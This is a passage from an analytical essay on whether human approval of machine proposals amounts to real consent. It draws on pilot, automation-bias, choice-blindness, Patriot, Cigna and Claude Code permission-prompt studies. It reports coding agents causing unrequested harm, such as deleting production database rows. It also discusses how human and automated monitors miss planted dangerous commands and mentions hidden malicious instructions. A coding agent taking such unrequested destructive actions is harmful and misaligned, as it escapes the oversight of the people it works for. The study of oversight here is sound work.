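In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended strict sets to sequences of actions, where each choice, unlike a label on a photograph, can affect what a person is able to do next. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the rest of the fire spread at random to neighbouring tiles.

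An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile, with the scores adjusted to run from 0 to 1. The system let the player choose only tiles whose score, after a small random boost, was within a margin ε of the best one, and it faded the rest. The player could choose any burning tile when ε was 1, but usually only the agent's top choice when ε was 0.

Each participant played ten games, with different margins. At the best margin, players scored 29.65% better than people playing without the system and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. The agent alone therefore achieved most of the improvement over unaided players, and the people added a little. Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy task, and say that systems for high-stakes uses would also need to account for safety and fairness.

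They describe ε as controlling the level of human agency, and they use an algorithm to find the value of ε that gives the highest average score. The algorithm tries several values, drops the ranges that do badly and tests the rest more finely. In principle the result should be at least as good as the person or the agent alone, because the search includes both extremes. But if people could only make an agent's choices worse, the search would set ε to 0. The player would then have only one tile to click, and the log would still record a human selecting every action.

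The faded tiles showed players which options they had lost, but this disclosure didn't let them choose those options. This may not matter much in a game where everyone wants to save the forest and the score measures how well they do. But when people and designers want different things, a higher score doesn't show that people got what they would have authorised. Someone who knew the average benefit and the risk of harm could reasonably agree in advance to use strict sets. That agreement, rather than their later clicks, would then authorise the restriction.

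The more recent *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) develops a general theory for choices in which the outcome depends on the action. Each action a has its own possible outcome, Y(a), and a utility function u(a, y) gives the value of taking action a and getting outcome y. This is closer to choosing a database repair, where success depends on what the repair does and on how much the employee minds losing old records. If the developer supplies the utility function without asking the employee, the set may contain the best actions by the developer's priorities but leave out the one the employee would have wanted.

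### What pilots overlooked when a computer proposed the route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied thirty airline pilots who were free to ignore a computer's proposal. The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a planning program to reroute a flight already in the air. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the program, and all thirty worked through the same four cases.

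- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes, and the program calculated the fuel, time and recommended altitudes.
- In the constraints version, pilots could also say how much turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case.

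Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the automatic suggestion would be poor, and they predicted that some pilots would choose it because the computer had recommended it. Thunderstorms lay across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Because the program treated the forecast as certain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge. One pilot with the sketching version instead drew several routes to the west, checked them for turbulence and fuel, and kept looking for a better one after deciding which to start flying.

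The first case helps explain why a suggestion might have this effect, since the suggested route was reasonable. All thirty pilots went north of a storm. In the constraints and automatic groups, nine of the ten pilots in each group took the program's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, while six stayed farther north. Six sketching pilots worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

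The experimenters told the automatic group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own, but most of these pilots didn't explore the alternatives to the suggestion. Layton and colleagues think calling this overreliance explains little. Pilots who drew the route leg by leg had to decide when to turn south towards the destination. They had to zoom in on the map to draw that leg, and there they could see how close the turn came to the forecast storm, which prompted some to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots checking a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

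These results support asking for the person's own proposal first, although doing so has a drawback. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm, while 19 of the 20 pilots in the other groups went north. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the winds, so they missed the headwinds to the south. With only ten pilots in each group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that people need the computer's alternatives as well as their own. A program could ask the pilot to sketch a route, then show its own for comparison.

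How concrete the person's proposal is may also matter. Pilots in the constraints group could state what they wanted before the program proposed a route, but in the first case they explored no more routes than the automatic group did. For the coding agent, asking the employee how much downtime is acceptable may therefore encourage less exploration than asking what they think is wrong and how they would fix it.

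### Sharing the work of generating options

Adding the person's ideas to the machine's doesn't always improve the result. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people perform a simulated control task under different levels of automation. The levels differed in whether the person or the computer monitored displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. The automation also failed several times, which let the researchers see how well people recovered.

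Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone. Comparing two sets of ideas takes time, which may be a problem in a task that keeps changing while the person thinks. The result is evidence against assuming that a mixed list combines the strengths of both, though asking for the person's proposal first may still be reasonable when there is no hurry.

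When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. This counts against the view that making the final choice keeps a person informed. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the action, but only while everything worked normally. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves found it harder to recover.

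The employee using the coding agent chooses the repair, but the agent carries it out. If the results from a fast control task also hold for a database repair, choosing the repair does little for the employee's awareness, and carrying it out themselves would have prepared them for a failure.

### Evidence in place of recommendations

Computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that machines give people evidence for and against hypotheses instead of recommending what to do. Suppose the employee suspects that the database index is damaged. The agent might report that some bookings appear in a search by number but not in a search by guest name, which supports the suspicion. It might also report that a few bookings appear in neither search, so a damaged index cannot be the whole explanation. The employee would then know something about the fault before considering a repair.

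The proposal fits what Layton and colleagues observed, since the pilots who built their own routes were the ones who looked closely at the uncertain part of the forecast. But whoever builds the machine still has some of the agenda setter's power, because the machine selects the evidence. If it also supplies the hypotheses, as it must for a receptionist who has no idea what is wrong with the database, it can leave out the right one, just as a prediction set can. People who weigh the evidence themselves may also do worse than they would with a short list of good actions when an algorithm is much better than people at the task, as in the wildfire game.

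Evidence about the fault also doesn't determine how to repair it. Even if the employee correctly concludes that the index is damaged, the agent could rebuild it on the live system or on a copy, with or without a backup. If the agent makes those decisions alone, the employee has chosen only the diagnosis.

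## Whether people examine and mean what they select

An employee who can see and refuse every repair the coding agent considered may still press a button without reading what it will do. Another may read the description but press the button only to find out what happens. The log records both selections the same way. Researchers have studied cockpits, public offices and software to measure how often people check what machines propose. Psychologists have tested how well people's choices show what they wanted.

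### Conflicts that pilots let through

Management by consent is a safeguard only if the person giving consent notices when something is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to air traffic controllers' instructions about route and altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot could have handled by refusing or stepping in. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead.

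The conflicts were of two types defined earlier in Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It might break another rule of the flight or tell the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out differently. Pilots were worse at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

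For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway in a 757's flight management computer, the computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent, because its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the flight to a parallel runway, those limits still apply, and a pilot who doesn't notice the deletion will miss an assigned altitude. Similarly, the employee who picked "move the data to a new table" asked for one change and also lost the old table.

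*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) explains why extra actions are so hard to catch. Pilots of highly automated aircraft check the indications that would confirm what they expect the aircraft to do and no longer scan all their instruments in turn, so they don't look for the effects of an action they don't know about. Displays can make this worse. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers, so a log showing that a pilot opened the right page would not establish that the pilot noticed the error.

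Automation that saves pilots work can also remove a reason to read an instruction closely. Pilots whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some of them presumed the autopilot was faulty and started troubleshooting it. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

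In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots' low trust in automated systems contributed to poor detection of mistakes, as did high trust in air traffic control. A pilot who trusts the controller has little reason to question a clearance. The effect of low trust in automation is more surprising, because one might expect distrustful pilots to check it more carefully. This result suggests that warning people not to trust a machine may do little to help them find its mistakes.

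The researchers put a conflict in every descent, so these studies measure how well pilots detect conflicts but not how often conflicts arise. Accidents show that the problem also occurs outside simulators. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach that left them short of time. They entered "R" in the flight computer, intending a navigation point called Rozo, but in the computer "R" stood for a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn almost completely around while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise it was off course, and it crashed into a mountain.

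### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an *omission error* when they fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't point it out. They make a *commission error* when they follow the machine's advice without checking it against the other information they have. For example, an employee makes a commission error if the agent wrongly diagnoses a fault in the database index and the employee picks the repair for it, ignoring bookings that no index fault could explain.

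In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave student participants a simulated flight task. Some worked with gauges alone, and others also had an automated aid that was usually right. On events the aid failed to announce, people with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and participants had been told the gauges were always accurate.

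The bias may also grow with use. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws on his own experiments to report that people relied more over time on assistance that gave them direct answers. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. An agency that judged such a system by its first months might record faster work and few complaints while its staff were losing the habit of checking the system's answers.

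### What override rates show

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which proposals were wrong. They can more easily count the *override rate*, the share of machine proposals that people reject or change. For example, in 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and the third group, about 30% of the unemployed, received little in practice. The government intended the program to be advisory, and clerks could override its result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100.

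Clerks accepted the program's results more than 99% of the time, but in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should be changed. Clerks mostly accepted the results because they lacked time to consider each one, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many cases, selecting a result under this pressure probably did not amount to approval.

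The rate can also miss disagreement that clerks express in other ways. They filled in the program's questionnaire during an interview, matching what the unemployed person said to options on a list, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different result could have picked a different obstacle and then accepted the new score. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's result effectively determined the decision in many offices and was one part of a broader assessment in others, and that in some cases staff might adjust decisions to suit the unemployed person.

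A small formula shows what is missing from an override rate. Let b be the share of proposals that people ought to reject, d the share of those bad proposals that they do reject, and f the share of sound proposals that they reject by mistake or for reasons of taste. Then:

override rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

Suppose clerks never reject a sound result, so f is zero. We would see an override rate of 1% if one result in 100 were wrong and clerks caught every one, or if 20 in 100 were wrong and clerks caught one in twenty. To tell attentive clerks from inattentive ones, someone has to measure b or d separately.

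Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

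So automation bias is not inevitable. The hotline workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the employee has seen only three short descriptions of repairs and has no similar information to check them against.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The most detailed recent figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, an AI company. When users review its actions manually, it asks permission before actions such as running a command, unless they have set rules that allow them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

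The 97% approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one prompt in 100 deserves refusal. Users who refused all of those and about 2% of the harmless prompts would approve 97% overall. Users who refused only 14% of the bad prompts and about 2.9% of the harmless ones would have the same approval rate.

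Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment to measure d directly. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, since only the text had changed.

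The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated classifier that reviews each action in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Human review would have added little to the automated check. The testers blocked six commands that the check allowed, and the check blocked 800 that the testers approved. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. This assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way if they had known about the check, but they might well have paid even less attention.

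With over a thousand testers, chance can't explain a gap of this size, but other features of the experiment might explain part of it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, so some may have thought nothing there could do real damage. But being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

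The comparison with the automated check needs more caution. A check that blocked every command would score 100% on this test, so the 89% means little without the share of harmless commands also blocked, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment. Anthropic also makes the agent and published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default on several of its plans.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model rate the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to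 production systems themselves. If users follow that advice, the sessions with manual approval will include more high-stakes work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but he points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the claim about how well auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The tester experiment needs independent confirmation too, ideally with people working on their own projects.

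Even if the true detection rate is two or three times higher in ordinary work, most approvals of a dangerous command would still come from people who had not recognised the danger. Under the conditions for consent, they have not approved the dangerous effect. Someone who had a clear prompt and enough time may still bear some responsibility for missing the danger, as Edward's daydreaming board member does, but people are unlikely to pay close attention to the fiftieth prompt of a session.

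### Accepting a suggestion in order to check it

Some people deliberately accept a proposal before they have judged it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. The programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took up more than a fifth of their time. One of the labels was for accepting a suggestion without fully examining it and planning to return to it later.

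Accepting code before examining it is often sensible. The code appears as grey text at the cursor until the programmer accepts it. The programmer can then run it, edit it or delete it, and deleting it takes very little effort. Accepting therefore means something like "put it where I can look at it". A company that counted every acceptance as approval would overstate how much of the code its programmers had judged to be good, and its override rate would leave out the code they accepted and later deleted.

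The habit of accepting code and checking it afterwards becomes dangerous when a person carries it over to a system that acts as soon as they click. An employee used to working this way may pick C intending to check it later, but by then the agent has deleted the old table. A designer could separate choosing C to check it from authorising a permanent change by offering "Try this on a copy" beside "Run this now".

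### Choice blindness

Experiments on *choice blindness* have found that people can fail to notice when they receive something other than what they chose. This suggests that asking someone about a choice later may not reliably confirm it, even if they examined the options and picked one sincerely.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the woman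 they had rejected had.

The participants had no stake in which photograph they got, and the two faces were of the same general kind. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions, which might seem harder to swap. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with statements about moral issues, then secretly altered two of the statements so that the answers expressed the opposite view. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the altered statements, and many argued for the reversed position.

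These experiments cast doubt on what people say about their choices afterwards. They do not show that the original choices were insincere, since a person who picked the first face may really have preferred it. The doubt matters for Simmons's exception, where a person confirms later that silence meant consent. Suppose the agent carries out a repair the employee did not pick, and a manager asks the employee why they chose it. The employee may defend that repair, and the answer would be poor evidence of what they wanted at the time. However, a swapped database repair may be easier to notice than a swapped photograph because it has practical consequences.

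The same caution applies to people who choose between two answers from a language model so that developers can train the model on their preferences. Their explanation of a recorded choice is weak evidence that they made that choice.

### Preferences that the proposal creates

A machine can also change what people want while they are deciding. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggested text favoured one side. Their posts were more likely to take that side, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards had moved the same way.

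A person persuaded by a sound argument can consent to the change of mind, but people may not know where their new opinion came from. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports later experiments with more than 2,500 participants, most of whom did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their attitudes from shifting.

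This makes it harder to separate what a person choosing a repair wanted from what the machine proposed. If the employee had no view about moving tables and favours it after reading the agent's description, the selection matches the employee's preference. But it is weaker evidence that C suits the employee's purposes, because part of the preference came from the description. Designers therefore have another reason to ask for a record of what the employee wants before showing any proposal.

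### Asking for a judgement first

People who form a view first can compare the machine's proposal with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they had to ask for it.

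Participants using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the suggestion at once with an explanation, though they still followed many. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most. A company that chose its approval screen by customer preference would therefore tend to choose one that encouraged customers to accept. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so those least inclined to check gained less.

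In the pilot studies, pilots missed the automation's extra actions because they checked only the effects they expected. Similarly, an employee who writes down a preferred repair may still not think about deletions. The agent could instead ask the employee what should change and what should stay the same, then mark every step of its plan that goes beyond the answer. If the employee had asked only for searches to work again, the agent would mark "Delete old table." This design wasn't tested in the studies described here, but it shows the comparison on the screen, so the employee doesn't have to think of making it.

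Explanations are a more common but less dependable remedy. Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis, which found that explanations reduce overreliance only when people have a good reason to scrutinise the machine's output and when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task without help. The agent's two-page account of a database fault would probably not meet the second condition when the reader is a hotel receptionist.

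### Fewer and larger decisions

People rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, which suggests that they engage more when a designer gives them fewer and larger decisions. A plan is also easier to compare with a goal. The employee may have no opinion on a command that copies rows between tables, but may well object to moving the whole database on a Friday afternoon.

However, the two percentages measure different things. People reject plans because they want a different approach, the agent has misunderstood the task, or they have thought of something to add. Anthropic doesn't report how often users notice a dangerous step in a plan, and such a step may be harder to spot among twenty others than in a separate prompt. A better comparison would put the same dangerous command in a plan for one group and in a separate prompt for another.

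The tester experiment also gives a rough limit on what shorter sessions could achieve. If fatigue caused the whole decline, keeping testers as fresh as they were at the start would raise detection among those who tired from about 5% to about 17%, but testers overall would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore worthwhile, but most of the failures in the experiment need another remedy.

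### Planted test cases

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on screening luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, searchers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands faces a similar problem in spotting a harmful one, and pilots who rarely meet a conflict may detect an even smaller share of conflicts than those who met one in every simulated descent.

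Airport security systems deal with this partly by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. They also found that rarity mostly made people less willing to report a target, not less able to see one. Planted cases should therefore make people more willing to object, and some of the extra objections will be to harmless things.

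A coding agent could occasionally show a fake request to delete a database, run nothing, and tell users afterwards whether they had caught it. This would keep users alert and let their employer estimate d, the share of bad proposals they reject, which can't be determined from an override rate. The fake requests would have to resemble real dangers, because users who learned to spot an obviously absurd deletion might still approve a plausible one. Showing too many fake requests would add to the prompts that tire people out.

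### Making people answerable for accuracy

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission than people who were not accountable for either. Holding people accountable can therefore make them check more.

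Whether people examine what they select depends on what they have to answer for. Polish clerks were accountable to supervisors, but accepting the computer's result seemed safer than changing it, because they feared trouble if someone later questioned a decision. An employer who wants staff to examine proposals would have to ask for reasons when they accept one as well as when they override it. Giving reasons takes time, and the clerks gave the results so little thought mainly because they lacked time.

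Employers and users may prefer to leave routine checking to software, given how poorly the testers did. If Anthropic's figures hold up elsewhere, this could prevent many more accidents than asking people to check more carefully. But an automated check can only block a command or let it through, and has no authority of its own to consent for the employee. Any command it lets through must therefore depend on permission the employee gave earlier, probably before the agent generated the command.

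## Consent inferred from silence, batch sign-off and standing permission

An employee can authorise a command without choosing it, by letting a veto window pass, signing off a batch or giving standing permission. Others then have to infer from that conduct that the employee accepted the command.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What others infer | Where the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
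| Veto window | Lets the time run out | The person saw the proposal and accepted it | The person was absent, misunderstood it or had too little time |
| Batch sign-off | Presses one button for a list | The person judged every item acceptable | The person judged a few items, or none |
| Standing permission | Writes or accepts a rule | The person would accept anything the rule covers | The rule covers actions the person never imagined |

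### What silence at the end of a veto window shows

To stop a bad action, a person has to notice the machine's announcement, see what is wrong, decide to object and get the objection through, all before the veto window closes.

The employee's silence may reveal little about whether they consented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coding agent announces 100 repairs over a year and the employee misses 30 of the notices. Of the 70 repairs they read about, they accept 60 and object to 10, but they stop only eight of those in time. The agent then carries out 92 repairs without hearing from the employee. All 92 look the same in the log, although the employee had accepted only 60 of them, or 65%.

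If the agent started the countdown only when the employee opened the notice, it would carry out 62 repairs without a reply, and the employee would have accepted 60 of those, or 97%. Silence would then be much better evidence of consent, but the 30 repairs with unread notices would be delayed.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on what delay costs. Let q be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, W the loss if a wrong action runs, and D the loss if a right one has to wait. When nobody answers, acting is the better bet if

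q × W < (1 − q) × D, which means q < D / (W + D).

If a wrong repair does 100 units of harm and delaying a correct one does 5, the agent should act on silence only when the chance of a mistake is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. When delay would be disastrous, as when a missile is approaching, acting may be right even if the chance of a mistake is high. But this argument doesn't rely on consent, since it would justify acting just as well if the person in charge were asleep.

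### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it works by consent, firing only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it works by exception, firing unless an operator halts the engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, recounts Patriot's history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

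The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and identification is harder, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of the early 1990s, because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to take part in each step of an engagement.

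During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a design suits heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to endanger someone.

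The F-18 was lost after commanders had tried to add a safeguard. After the Tornado incident, units put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, Patriot now needed human consent to fire, which automatic mode did not otherwise require. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the units to prepare, so he gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

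The director thought his action would only prepare the system to fire, but it made the system fire. He had not selected the F-18 or agreed to fire at anything. Simmons's first condition for tacit consent, that the person knows the situation calls for consent, was therefore not met. It is also doubtful that the conditions about time were met. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so the crew could still object after launch, but only briefly, and Hawley has never believed that they knew for certain they had engaged an F-18. Aborting also meant overruling a system the crew had learned to trust and risking letting a real missile through.

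An Army board of inquiry nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Even if the board was right, it showed only that the director was careless in failing to stop the missile, not that he had agreed to launch it. An inquiry that treats the two alike will tend to overlook whoever made firing the default.

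Other failures contributed to the shootings. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly, and Patriot batteries often had weak links to other units. But the Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

After the second shooting, the Air Force restored consent by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile often arrives before authorisation can be given, so the order in practice removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the consequences of the delay were never tested.

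Hawley is also sceptical of rules that only require a person to be present. US policy had long required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it, and he found that officials considered the requirement met by little more than someone's presence at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The same could happen with a coding agent whose veto window appears on the screen of a hotel receptionist, who can press Stop but has no way of telling when to.

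### Batch sign-off at Cigna

Someone who signs a batch has at least acted, and the signature identifies them. In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for some routine tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If so, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors.

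Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

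Cigna denied claims in batches because it was cheaper than reviewing them individually. Having a nurse and a doctor examine a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests themselves, so Cigna had previously paid many of these bills. In 2014, it added a test of the nervous system to the list after its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

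Cigna published an eight-point reply in July 2023, accusing the press of factual errors. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. It also says that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna describes the software as simple sorting without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and says medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, adds that, according to the company, claims go to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

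Much of this is compatible with the allegations. The 94% are claims that Cigna pays without a doctor's review, and the allegations concern the rest. A limit of 50 also fits the former doctor's description, and a batch of 50 takes one minute at 1.2 seconds each. The disagreement is over whether doctors review the mismatches in any meaningful sense. Cigna gives no other figure in its eight points for how long the doctors spend. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica on the record that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

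Muney argues that the list catches only claims that Cigna has a right to refuse, and that reading every file would be an administrative hassle. This argument has some merit. If a doctor has studied the rule for a medical test, and the rule depends only on facts on the bill, reading 50 files may add nothing. By signing, the doctor would then be approving the rule and applying it to every claim it covers.

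Decisions can go wrong when the file contains something the rule leaves out. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, which he could hardly have had without a test. An independent reviewer then read his records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how common such mistakes are, and nobody can count them without opening files.

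Doctors could learn something about the denials without opening every file. Suppose a doctor read 60 files chosen at random from a month's denials and found no mistakes. If 5% of the denials were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. The doctor would therefore have good reason to think that fewer than one denial in 20 was wrong. This would support approving the rule, but the doctor would still not have judged the unopened cases individually.

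Appeals are a poor substitute for checking, because relying on them also means inferring consent from silence. In one internal document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Former employees said many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than go through an appeal. Others may owe nothing, since Cigna says that doctors in its network should not bill patients for these denials. In either case, a patient may disagree with the medical decision and still not appeal.

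Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023, and at the end of March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its medical directors used the PxDx software. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, made a plausible case. He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx, and all the plaintiffs' legal claims for unpaid benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that he left the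 plaintiffs free to amend those claims.

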